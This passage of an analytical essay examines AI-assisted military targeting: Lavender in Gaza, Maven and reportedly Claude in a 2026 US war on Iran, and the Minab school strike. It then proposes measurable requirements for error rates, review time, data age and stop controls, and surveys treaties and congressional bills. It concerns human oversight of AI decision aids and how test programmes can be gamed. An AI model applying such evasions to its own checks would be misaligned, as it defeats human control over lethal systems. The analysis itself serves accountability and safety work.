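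Pressure from commanders may also have shortened the checks. One of Abraham's sources recalled superiors shouting at intelligence staff to bring them more targets. Commanders could do that in any war, but analysts with a ranked list of 37,000 people could no longer answer that they had run out of names.

### The American campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel began a joint war against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software that NATO had bought the year before. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. US Central Command's version included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026).

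Officials praised the system for its speed. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools let American leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". This is close to the US joint staff's 2000 definition of decision superiority, which also combined quality and speed. That month, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted a statement that AI could turn hours or days of work "into seconds". In *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*, Lee (2026) reports that Hegseth told senators "targeting cycles" were among the areas where AI gives an advantage.

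The published figures sometimes count targets that the software proposed and sometimes strikes that forces carried out:

| What the figure counts | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Targets struck in the first 24 hours | More than 1,000 | O'Connor |
| Targets generated and ranked with Maven in the first 24 hours | About 1,000 | Kane and Chaudhry |
| Strikes in 38 days | 13,000 | Pentagon data in Kane and Chaudhry |
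| Average strikes a day over 38 days | About 342 | Calculated |
| Average for the 37 days after the first | About 324 | Calculated, if each first-day target took one strike |

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the same total of 13,000 but dates it to the one-month mark, which would mean about 430 a day. The two totals may also count slightly different things, because one target can take several strikes.

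The similar figures for proposed and struck targets on the first day could mean that forces attacked nearly everything Maven proposed, or that reporters applied one number to two different things. The first reading would mean that the officers reviewing Maven's 1,000 proposals rejected almost none. By comparison, Israel attacked half the targets that Kochavi's machine proposed. But even a low ratio of strikes to proposals doesn't prove careful review, since an air force may leave a target alone because it lacks a missile.

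Kane and Chaudhry also cite the book *Project Maven*, which reports that the programme has since sped up targeting to 5,000 targets in a day. This figure probably refers to proposed targets, or to the number the system can handle, because striking 5,000 targets in one day would account for 38 percent of the whole campaign.

### The strike on the school

At around 10:45 a.m. on the first day of the war, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab. The school stood beside a naval compound that had once included its site. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. Other counts range from about 150 to at least 175, and a Bloomberg investigation counted at least 123 children among the dead.

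President Trump blamed Iran. Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero (2026), of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, pointed out that journalists had found evidence of a Tomahawk missile, which only the United States was using in this war. Hegseth said on television that the military was still investigating and that it never targeted civilians. Central Command declined to comment on whether AI had played a part.

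The first reports from inside the investigation attributed the strike to old data. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* (2026) summarised a New York Times report on the preliminary findings in March. Bloomberg gave a fuller account in September, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. Erfan's partisan newsletter article, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), retells that account in detail.

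By 2017, Iranian builders had apparently walled the school off from the naval compound and given it separate entrances. A commercial satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. American databases still listed the site as military. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, also reports that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database. This warning seems never to have reached the people who could have acted on it, though O'Connor mentions press reports of "ignored warnings".

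The Pentagon had also dismantled most of the offices that try to prevent civilian harm. On Hegseth's orders, it cut their staff by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people. The team at Central Command went from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

According to the same account, staff used Maven to build and vet target lists in minutes, work that had once taken hours. Some at Central Command expected the software to warn them of old or inconsistent intelligence, but it gave no warning about Minab.

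### The dispute over AI's part

Erfan's headline attributes the strike to AI, but the article describes heavy reliance on AI as one of three failures, alongside outdated intelligence and the staff cuts. The headline of a French summary of the Bloomberg report, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* (2026), similarly attributes the strike to Palantir's AI, but the summary's opening lists the AI among several contributing factors.

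Palantir told Bloomberg that it was "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that nothing showed its software was at fault. If this statement and the account of Central Command's expectations are both right, some staff relied on a check that the supplier didn't think it had to provide. Palantir later added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags errors that human reviewers have missed. This suggests that the company could have built such a check earlier if a customer had required it, though it is not an admission of fault. By November, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) was describing the company's new emphasis on protecting civilians.

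Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, made a similar point to O'Connor when he said that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them. In his experience, such harm often starts with a false assumption that nobody challenges, and AI that copies existing procedures can spread the assumption faster.

The evidence about Claude is weaker. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* (2026) concludes from the analyses then available that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive role in selecting targets. Both could be true, for example if Claude ranked a list that already contained the school and so passed on a years-old error. The Next Web reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes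 the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike.

At the time, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the use of its models. Amodei refused to give the department unrestricted access because he was concerned about domestic mass surveillance and fully automated attacks, NOTUS reports in *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026). A ban on fully automated attacks would probably not have saved the school, because the published accounts describe staff using software to vet targets, not a weapon that chose its own target.

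### An investigation without a published result

The Pentagon began investigating the school strike in March and interviewed service members involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* (2026). The article cites a CNN report that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence. In July, an Associated Press article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted an American official saying the military had evidence "almost immediately" that it had hit the site of the school. The Pentagon still hadn't released its findings by 26 November 2026, almost nine months after the strike.

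Lawmakers demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. Congress also had trouble learning about the wider use of AI. NOTUS found in March that leaders of the House defence committees did not know how the military was using AI in Iran. Senator Mark Kelly asked officials how humans were involved before a strike (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026, *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Presses on AI-Enabled Drone Strikes and Human Oversight*).

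Witnesses at a hearing in Washington on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control as AI reduces the time to intervene (Oliverio (2026), *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This was almost certainly the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's undated notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), which names five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

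The hearing notice lists nobody from the Pentagon, Central Command, Palantir or Anthropic. Joe Chapa of the University of Massachusetts, who had worked on AI ethics for the US Air Force, was probably the closest to a military voice. The commission is a bipartisan House body that examines human rights and can't pass legislation. Its record of the hearing includes Abraham's article on Lavender, but the list of documents has no reply from the Israeli military.

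Steven Feldstein, the witness from Carnegie, later told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window to check intelligence. He also argued that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets. Faster targeting had helped destroy a great deal, but the war was still going on in November, when Iran was attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that used the Strait of Hormuz.

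### Did the tempo rise?

Both campaigns were faster than earlier ones. In Gaza, Israel struck about four times as many targets a day as it had in 2014. Kane and Chaudhry write that the first day in Iran was more than twice as fast as the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These comparisons use official or widely reported counts and don't depend on anonymous accounts of how the software works.

It is harder to say how much of the increase came from AI. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI* (2026), American officials had been preparing possible targets in Iran for years and had reportedly added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war. A force that starts a war with a long list of fixed targets can strike many of them on the first day if it has enough missiles and aircraft. The later average of about 324 strikes a day fits this explanation, but it also fits a shortage of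 weapons.

The best evidence for AI's contribution would be a comparison of the time staff needed to prepare similar targets with and without Maven. Bloomberg's report that hours became minutes suggests that Maven saved time, but no published study supports it. Kochavi's figures for Gaza, 50 targets a year versus 100 a day, are more specific, but they compare peacetime with wartime, when presumably more staff worked on targeting and more fighters revealed their positions.

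### Did the checks get shorter?

A higher tempo doesn't prove that each check was shorter. The military could have put more reviewers on duty, and officers may have checked many of the Iranian targets before the war. Central Command hasn't said how many people reviewed targets or how long the reviews took.

The evidence for Iran comes mainly from Bloomberg's anonymous officials and Feldstein's assessment. The officials were involved in the review, so they were in a position to know, but hours "condensed into minutes" may combine time saved on preparing information with time saved on judging the target. If Maven cut the time to find images and enter coordinates from three hours to five minutes, and the officer still took 20 minutes to judge the target, the review was not weakened. The cut in civilian-harm staff is firmer evidence of weaker review because it removed a separate group of people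 who might have objected.

The figure of 20 seconds to check a target in Gaza comes from one unnamed officer who did the work himself. It doesn't apply to every target, because Abraham's sources described longer checks for senior commanders. No public record confirms the figure, though the Israeli military's reply doesn't refute it.

### Did shorter checks cause the mistakes?

At Minab, the error was already in the database when the campaign began, and for much of that time nobody was in a hurry. A longer final check might still have caught it. Reviewers and analysts had several other chances to do so:

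| Chance to catch the error | What reportedly happened | Would more time before the strike have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the database after 2017 | The site stayed listed as military | No, the army already had years |
| Reading the analyst's note from 2019 | It stayed in an unconnected tool | Only if a reviewer had searched that tool |
| Comparing the site with a recent image | Vetting took minutes | Probably, if the reviewer had opened one |
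| Review by a civilian-harm officer | None took place | Only if someone was available to do it |
| Automatic warning of old data | Maven gave none | No, the software needed a different function |

The third row most strongly supports blaming speed, because a commercial image from eight years before the strike showed the football pitch and playground markings. A reviewer with that image and ten spare minutes would probably have questioned the target, but even an hour might not have helped someone who had only the database entry.

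The school was also a fixed building. Surprise may have been a good reason to hit many military sites at once on the first morning, and moving targets gave some reason to hurry; attacks that day killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. But neither reason prevented officers from checking fixed sites in the preceding weeks. Bloomberg reported that the order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February, so the deadline may have come from commanders rather than the target.

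Bad data can cause a similar disaster without AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of central intelligence, told Congress that officials had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but got its location wrong, and that several databases still listed the embassy's old address. An intelligence officer had doubted the target, but the warning did not stop the attack. The war in Iran had the same kinds of weakness, and a smaller civilian-protection staff had more targets to check.

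Poor image recognition seems a less likely cause at Minab, where the reported failure was that nobody compared an old label with a newer picture. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Those figures measure how well objects are recognised in pictures, and they are too old to describe the version used in 2026.

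It is even harder to connect short checks with particular errors in Gaza, because Abraham's article doesn't list individual strikes with the time spent on each and the target's correct identity. Officers who spend 20 seconds on a name will miss some errors that a longer inquiry would find. But the evidence doesn't show how many people died because officers missed such errors, and how many died because the army accepted their deaths when it attacked someone else.

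*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm in Somalia rose when the United States introduced early military AI to its targeting there. It found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm. These findings weaken the claim that AI by itself makes strikes safer. They are less useful as evidence that AI caused the increase, because the Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in 2017.

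The Pentagon's unreleased report could answer much of the question about Minab. Its investigators have interviewed people involved in the strike and may know who approved the target, how long that person had the file open, and whether the file contained any image taken after the wall was built.

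## How can a requirement ask for checking as well as speed?

A requirement can set numerical limits for checking, as it does for speed, so that testers can measure both. For a targeting aid, it can limit both how many mistakes get past the reviewer and how many seconds the software takes. Humanitarian lawyers, governments and members of the US Congress have proposed many of the necessary conditions, but usually without numbers, and most of their proposals are not binding.

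### Rewriting a speed requirement

Suppose an army wants software that finds rocket launchers in drone video and nominates them, meaning that it proposes them for attack. The first draft of the requirement reads, "The system shall nominate targets within 30 seconds." A version that also protected checking might read:

- The system shall help attack rocket launchers that stay in one place for 20 minutes on average. The process from first sight to impact shall take at most ten minutes, of which the software may use two.
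- At least 95 percent of the vehicles it nominates shall be launchers, and it shall find at least 80 percent of the launchers in view.
- No more than 1 percent of the targets that reviewers approve shall be wrong.
- A reviewer shall have up to four minutes for each target, and no order shall reach the gun crew without the reviewer's approval.
- The screen shall show the date and time of the observation behind each fact. The system shall block approval if the last sighting of the launcher is more than three minutes old, or the newest image of its surroundings more than 30 days old.
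- Until the crew fires, an operator shall be able to stop the attack within five seconds. If the link to the crew fails, the order shall lapse.
- The system shall pass its tests again after every change to its model, software or sources of data.

The figures are illustrative, but a real programme would have to justify each of them. The time window depends on the target. A launcher that stays for 20 minutes on average has a 61 percent chance of still being there after ten minutes. The software and the reviewer use six of those ten minutes, which leaves two for the crew to receive the order and aim, and two for the shell to arrive. Restoring the 30-second limit on the software would save a minute and a half and raise the chance to 65 percent, which is worthwhile if accuracy falls only slightly.

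Testers should time the whole process in a field trial with jamming, although this costs more than timing the software in a laboratory. A programme could appear to meet the time limit by starting the clock when the software reports a launcher instead of when the launcher first appears in the video.

### Counting the mistakes

To measure the share of valid nominations, testers need recordings in which they already know what each vehicle is. These recordings are expensive to collect and label because they should include decoys, buses and bad weather, and because the supplier must not have seen them.

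The mix of vehicles in the recordings also affects whether the tool passes. Suppose it finds 80 percent of launchers and mistakes 4 percent of other vehicles for launchers. If the recordings contain equal numbers of both, about 95 percent of its nominations are right and it passes. In a real area with 50 other vehicles for every launcher, only 29 percent would be right. To reach 95 percent there, the tool would have to mistake fewer than one in 1,000 of the other vehicles for launchers. A programme that tests on a convenient mix can therefore meet the requirement with a tool whose nominations are usually wrong in the field.

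The share of errors that pass review also depends on the reviewers. If 95 percent of nominations are right, reviewers have to catch about 81 percent of the wrong ones to keep errors below 1 percent of approved targets. If only 90 percent are right, they have to catch about 91 percent.

Testing this takes many cases. If testers check 299 approved targets and find no mistakes, they can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below 1 percent, because a system with a 1 percent error rate would get through 299 approvals without a mistake only about 5 percent of the time (0.99^299). At four minutes each, those reviews take about 20 hours. But a system with a true error rate of 0.5 percent, half the army's limit, would pass this test only 22 percent of the time. A fairer test would use more cases and allow a few mistakes.

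A programme could pass the test by picking its best officers as reviewers, or by letting reviewers reject every doubtful case. The testers should therefore use ordinary officers and report how many real launchers those officers rejected.

### Time, data and the power to stop

The officer is entitled to four minutes per target but may approve one sooner if sure. Logs and planted errors can show whether the officer really reviews the targets. The main difficulty is staffing. If the software sends one officer 30 nominations an hour, reviewing them for four minutes each would take two hours, so the army needs a second officer or has to hold some nominations back. If it does neither, the officer can't take the full four minutes on every target.

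The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence in the Military* (2025) similarly advises armed forces to consider "purposely slowing down at certain points" to leave time for deliberation. The ICRC, which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect people in war, calls this tactical patience but suggests no minimum time.

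The ICRC also wants users to be able to see how current the underlying data are. Kreps wants a record for every recommendation, which would include a timestamp. Testers can check the age limit by planting an outdated record and seeing whether the system blocks approval. To meet the limit, a drone must keep watching the launcher, and the army can't attack where it has no recent image. A programme could evade the limit by stamping each record with the date someone last copied it, so an entry dated last night may still describe a site as it looked ten years ago.

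Testers can sound an unannounced alarm to measure how quickly the stop control works. The test has to include the gun crew, because a supplier could offer a button that clears the operator's screen but leaves the order in the crew's queue. If orders lapse when the link fails, the enemy can save a launcher by jamming the link.

Once the recordings exist, software can replay them in hours, so repeating the tests after each update need not take long. But repeating the 20-hour review trial every month would take 240 hours of officers' time a year. The supplier may gradually learn what is in the recordings, so testers need new ones regularly. The requirement covers every change because a programme could otherwise avoid the tests by calling a new model a minor patch.

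Britain's JSP 936 already calls for new tests after updates. The ICRC recommends retesting a tool whenever its use changes, a modification alters its function or effects, or experience in war shows that its results fall short. It also recommends a process for suspending a tool if reviewers find a problem with reliability or safety. The tool would stay suspended until developers had fixed and retested it.

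### Measuring harder decisions

It is much harder to score whether a plan or a threat was wise than whether a vehicle is a rocket launcher. Annett wants measures of how well commanders can control escalation and how their decisions shape an adversary's behaviour. One such measure could come from running the same crisis game with and without the software. Observers would count how often players ended up in a wider war than they intended, and how often they could still reverse a choice after learning it was mistaken.

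Confidence scores are easier to check. About nine in ten of the nominations that a tool scores at 90 percent confidence should be right. Accurate scores matter for a rule Kreps proposes, under which high-confidence identifications could authorise immediate action, medium ones would need human review and low ones would need more information. If the tool is right only 80 percent of the time when its score is 95, the army will attack the wrong thing in one in five of the cases it has excused from review.

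Few ready-made tests cover targeting or command decisions, so a programme that wants to measure them will probably have to pay for its own. According to the newsletter codeproject, defence benchmarks make up only about 2 percent of AI evaluation efforts, and most of those focus on narrow fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity.

### International promises

In February 2026, governments met in A Coruña, Spain, for the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summit's outcome document, *Pathways to Action*, invites states to write testing into their procurement processes, link each system to the uses for which testers have validated it, and keep audit trails. An army that followed this advice would have to retest a tool validated on launchers before using it on buildings. The document also lists fatigue among the factors that should determine how people are involved,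 but it sets no error limit or minimum review time.

Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration on the day, Dawn reported. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45, including Britain, France, Germany, Ukraine, South Korea and Pakistan. The United States, China, Russia, India and Israel are not on the list. The previous summit's document had more than 60 endorsements, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. The A Coruña declaration is not legally binding, so even an endorser such as Britain could still buy an untested tool.

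The UN General Assembly has adopted two resolutions on military AI, 79/239 and 80/58, neither of which binds states. The first, adopted in December 2024, supported applying the law of war to military AI and asked the secretary-general to collect states' views. In August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross renewed a call for international rules on autonomous weapons, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported. They first made the call in 2023 and set 2026 as the target. A treaty would bind the states that joined it, but their call concerns machines that attack people on their own, not software that nominates launchers to an officer.

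The ICRC can't bind states either, though some of its recommendations restate duties they already have. For example, it says users must assess information from all sources reasonably available and never rely on the software's output alone. An army that ignores this can violate the law of war, whatever its contract with the supplier says.

### What Congress has passed and proposed

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 binds the Pentagon. The president signed it on 18 December 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Section 1533 orders the defense secretary to set up a team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The framework must include performance standards and testing procedures. The Barrier Removal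 Board can't waive this order, but how much protection it provides will depend on the numbers the team chooses.

The bills for fiscal 2027 are more specific, but neither was law by mid-October 2026. The full House had passed its version, while the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). In July the Senate had voted 50 to 46 to move towards debating its bill, but that was too few votes to proceed (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026).

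The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, which contains the text a subcommittee prepared in May, would give the Pentagon a year to update its rules, including Directive 3000.09, and extend them to AI that helps "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions to use force. The launcher tool would be covered. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Clark said ordinary planning involves many people with different expertise who check one another, and that AI removes some of that checking because its reasoning is so hard to follow.

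The updated rules would have to include ways for operators to override the software, testing in proportion to the risk, and procedures for fielding systems rapidly after a change of model. Twice a year until the end of 2032, the secretary would report which systems officials had approved, restricted or suspended.

Another section of the House Armed Services Committee text requires metrics for the time taken to evaluate, authorise, deploy and update AI. It requires no metric for errors, although the systems would still have to comply with existing test rules and a registry would track their performance. The same package includes an item on speeding up AI agents for "Joint Planning and Decision Advantage". The subcommittee wanted both speed and checks, but the regular measurements it asked for were mainly of speed.

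The Senate committee's text has stricter rules on keeping records and stopping systems. As Liang reports, systems would need a way to intervene or terminate, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. A repository would collect failures and near misses. The Pentagon's test office would check that systems work against enemies who adapt, but the department has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The text also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but Directive 3000.09 has used that phrase for years without a clear definition, so an officer with only ten seconds could meet the requirement on a generous reading.

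Most of the Senate text follows a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The Office of Senator Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026) describes two tiers of risk, with more human oversight for the higher one. PolicyRisk's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) says verifications under the bill would be valid for three years. A tool updated monthly could go through 36 versions on one verification, unless a change of model ended its validity early.

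According to a memo quoted in Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026), the bill would require oversight and a manual override "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". A good record can justify fewer reviews, but it is a poor reason to remove the override, which is meant for new conditions that the record doesn't cover.

Three House members introduced a separate bill in July that would require commanders, for five years, to verify AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI (Axios, *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, 2026). This would give reviewers the independent evidence they need, but it would not necessarily have saved the school in Minab, because the old database that listed the site as military didn't use AI either. The rule would work better if it also limited the age of the data.

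### Do fixed review times lose battles?

Review lets some targets escape. Without the four minutes of review, the process for attacking launchers would take six minutes, and the chance that a launcher was still there would rise from 61 to 74 percent. Suppose the tool makes 100 nominations, of which 95 are right, and reviewers catch four of the five mistakes. Review then lets about 13 more launchers escape and prevents four mistaken strikes. Review is worthwhile only if the army considers a mistaken strike more than about three times as bad as an escaped launcher.

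If only 29 of the 100 nominations are right, as in the area with 50 other vehicles per launcher, the same review lets about four more launchers escape but prevents 57 mistaken strikes. The case for review therefore depends heavily on how often the tool is wrong in the field, which is another reason to measure its error rate there.

One fixed time for every task would lose battles, so the rules have to vary with the task:

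| Task | Human check | Other protection |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting down a missile | A commander approves the area and conditions in advance | Strict limit on wrong identifications; a working stop control |
| Attacking a mobile launcher | One reviewer has up to four minutes | Limits on errors and on the age of data |
| Attacking a fixed building with no deadline | Two reviewers have hours or days | A recent image and a separate source |
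| Planning supplies | Staff check a sample | Users report errors |

The House members' bill follows the same principle by exempting missile defence. Annett would also let the human role change with tempo, uncertainty and the risk of escalation. People would approve each action in some phases and only supervise in others.

The objection still holds when a task changes suddenly. If the launcher is firing on the army's own troops, waiting four minutes may lead to more deaths than a mistake would. A commander could have the power to shorten the review if the system records each use and someone examines it afterwards. If commanders use this power every day, the army needs more reviewers or a different rule. Officials may also put a task in the fastest category because it has the fewest checks.

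Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, supports oversight by Congress but worries about "loosening the restrictions in a timely fashion" as AI improves. A requirement could set a date for testers to review each limit against new results. If a tool had become ten times more accurate, reviewers might then need to check only a sample of its nominations.

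### Rivals and slow purchases

Rivals may not adopt these rules. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the *Pathways to Action*, and Annett argues that fast AI gives more advantage than the "lethargic pace of norm development" does. But an army gains from many of the checks even if its enemy has none, because a mistaken strike wastes a missile and may hit the army's own troops. The objection that rivals may not follow the rules is strongest where both sides gain by striking first, since an army that pauses to check could lose weapons to one that doesn't. Only an agreement, or weapons that can survive a first strike, would remove that danger.

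Detailed requirements can also slow purchases, and General Murray blamed premature ones for the failure of Future Combat Systems. An army could avoid this problem by requiring only a report of error rates for early prototypes, then setting a limit on those rates before fielding. Because the limit describes a result, suppliers remain free to choose the design. Requirements are not the only cause of delay. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, writes that lawmakers worry that the Pentagon has not used the flexible buying powers it already has.

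Some delay would remain. The reviews take only 20 hours, but collecting realistic recordings of a new launcher could take months, and a small company may not be able to afford it. If soldiers are dying because they lack a tool, the army may reasonably field it first for a narrow use, with more reviewers, and finish the tests later.

Supporters of testing sometimes reply that it speeds up adoption because people trust systems that have passed. Kreps asserts that common thresholds and better records would not slow adoption, and codeproject argues that militaries struggle to justify investment in AI without benchmarks. Neither offers data. The closest experimental evidence is the study of West Point cadets, who changed their answers more often when researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. The study shows that a label can affect how much people rely on advice in a short exercise,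 but not that units adopt a tool sooner or that real tests have the same effect as the label.

Actual purchases offer mixed evidence on whether testing speeds adoption. Maven's record in member countries helped sell it to NATO, though a record of use is not a test result. GenAI.mil gained more than a million daily users before the Pentagon's common test methods were due, so people evidently adopt convenient office software without waiting for such methods. They might be more cautious about a tool that chooses targets, but nobody appears to have published a comparison of how quickly units adopted well-tested and poorly tested versions of such a tool.
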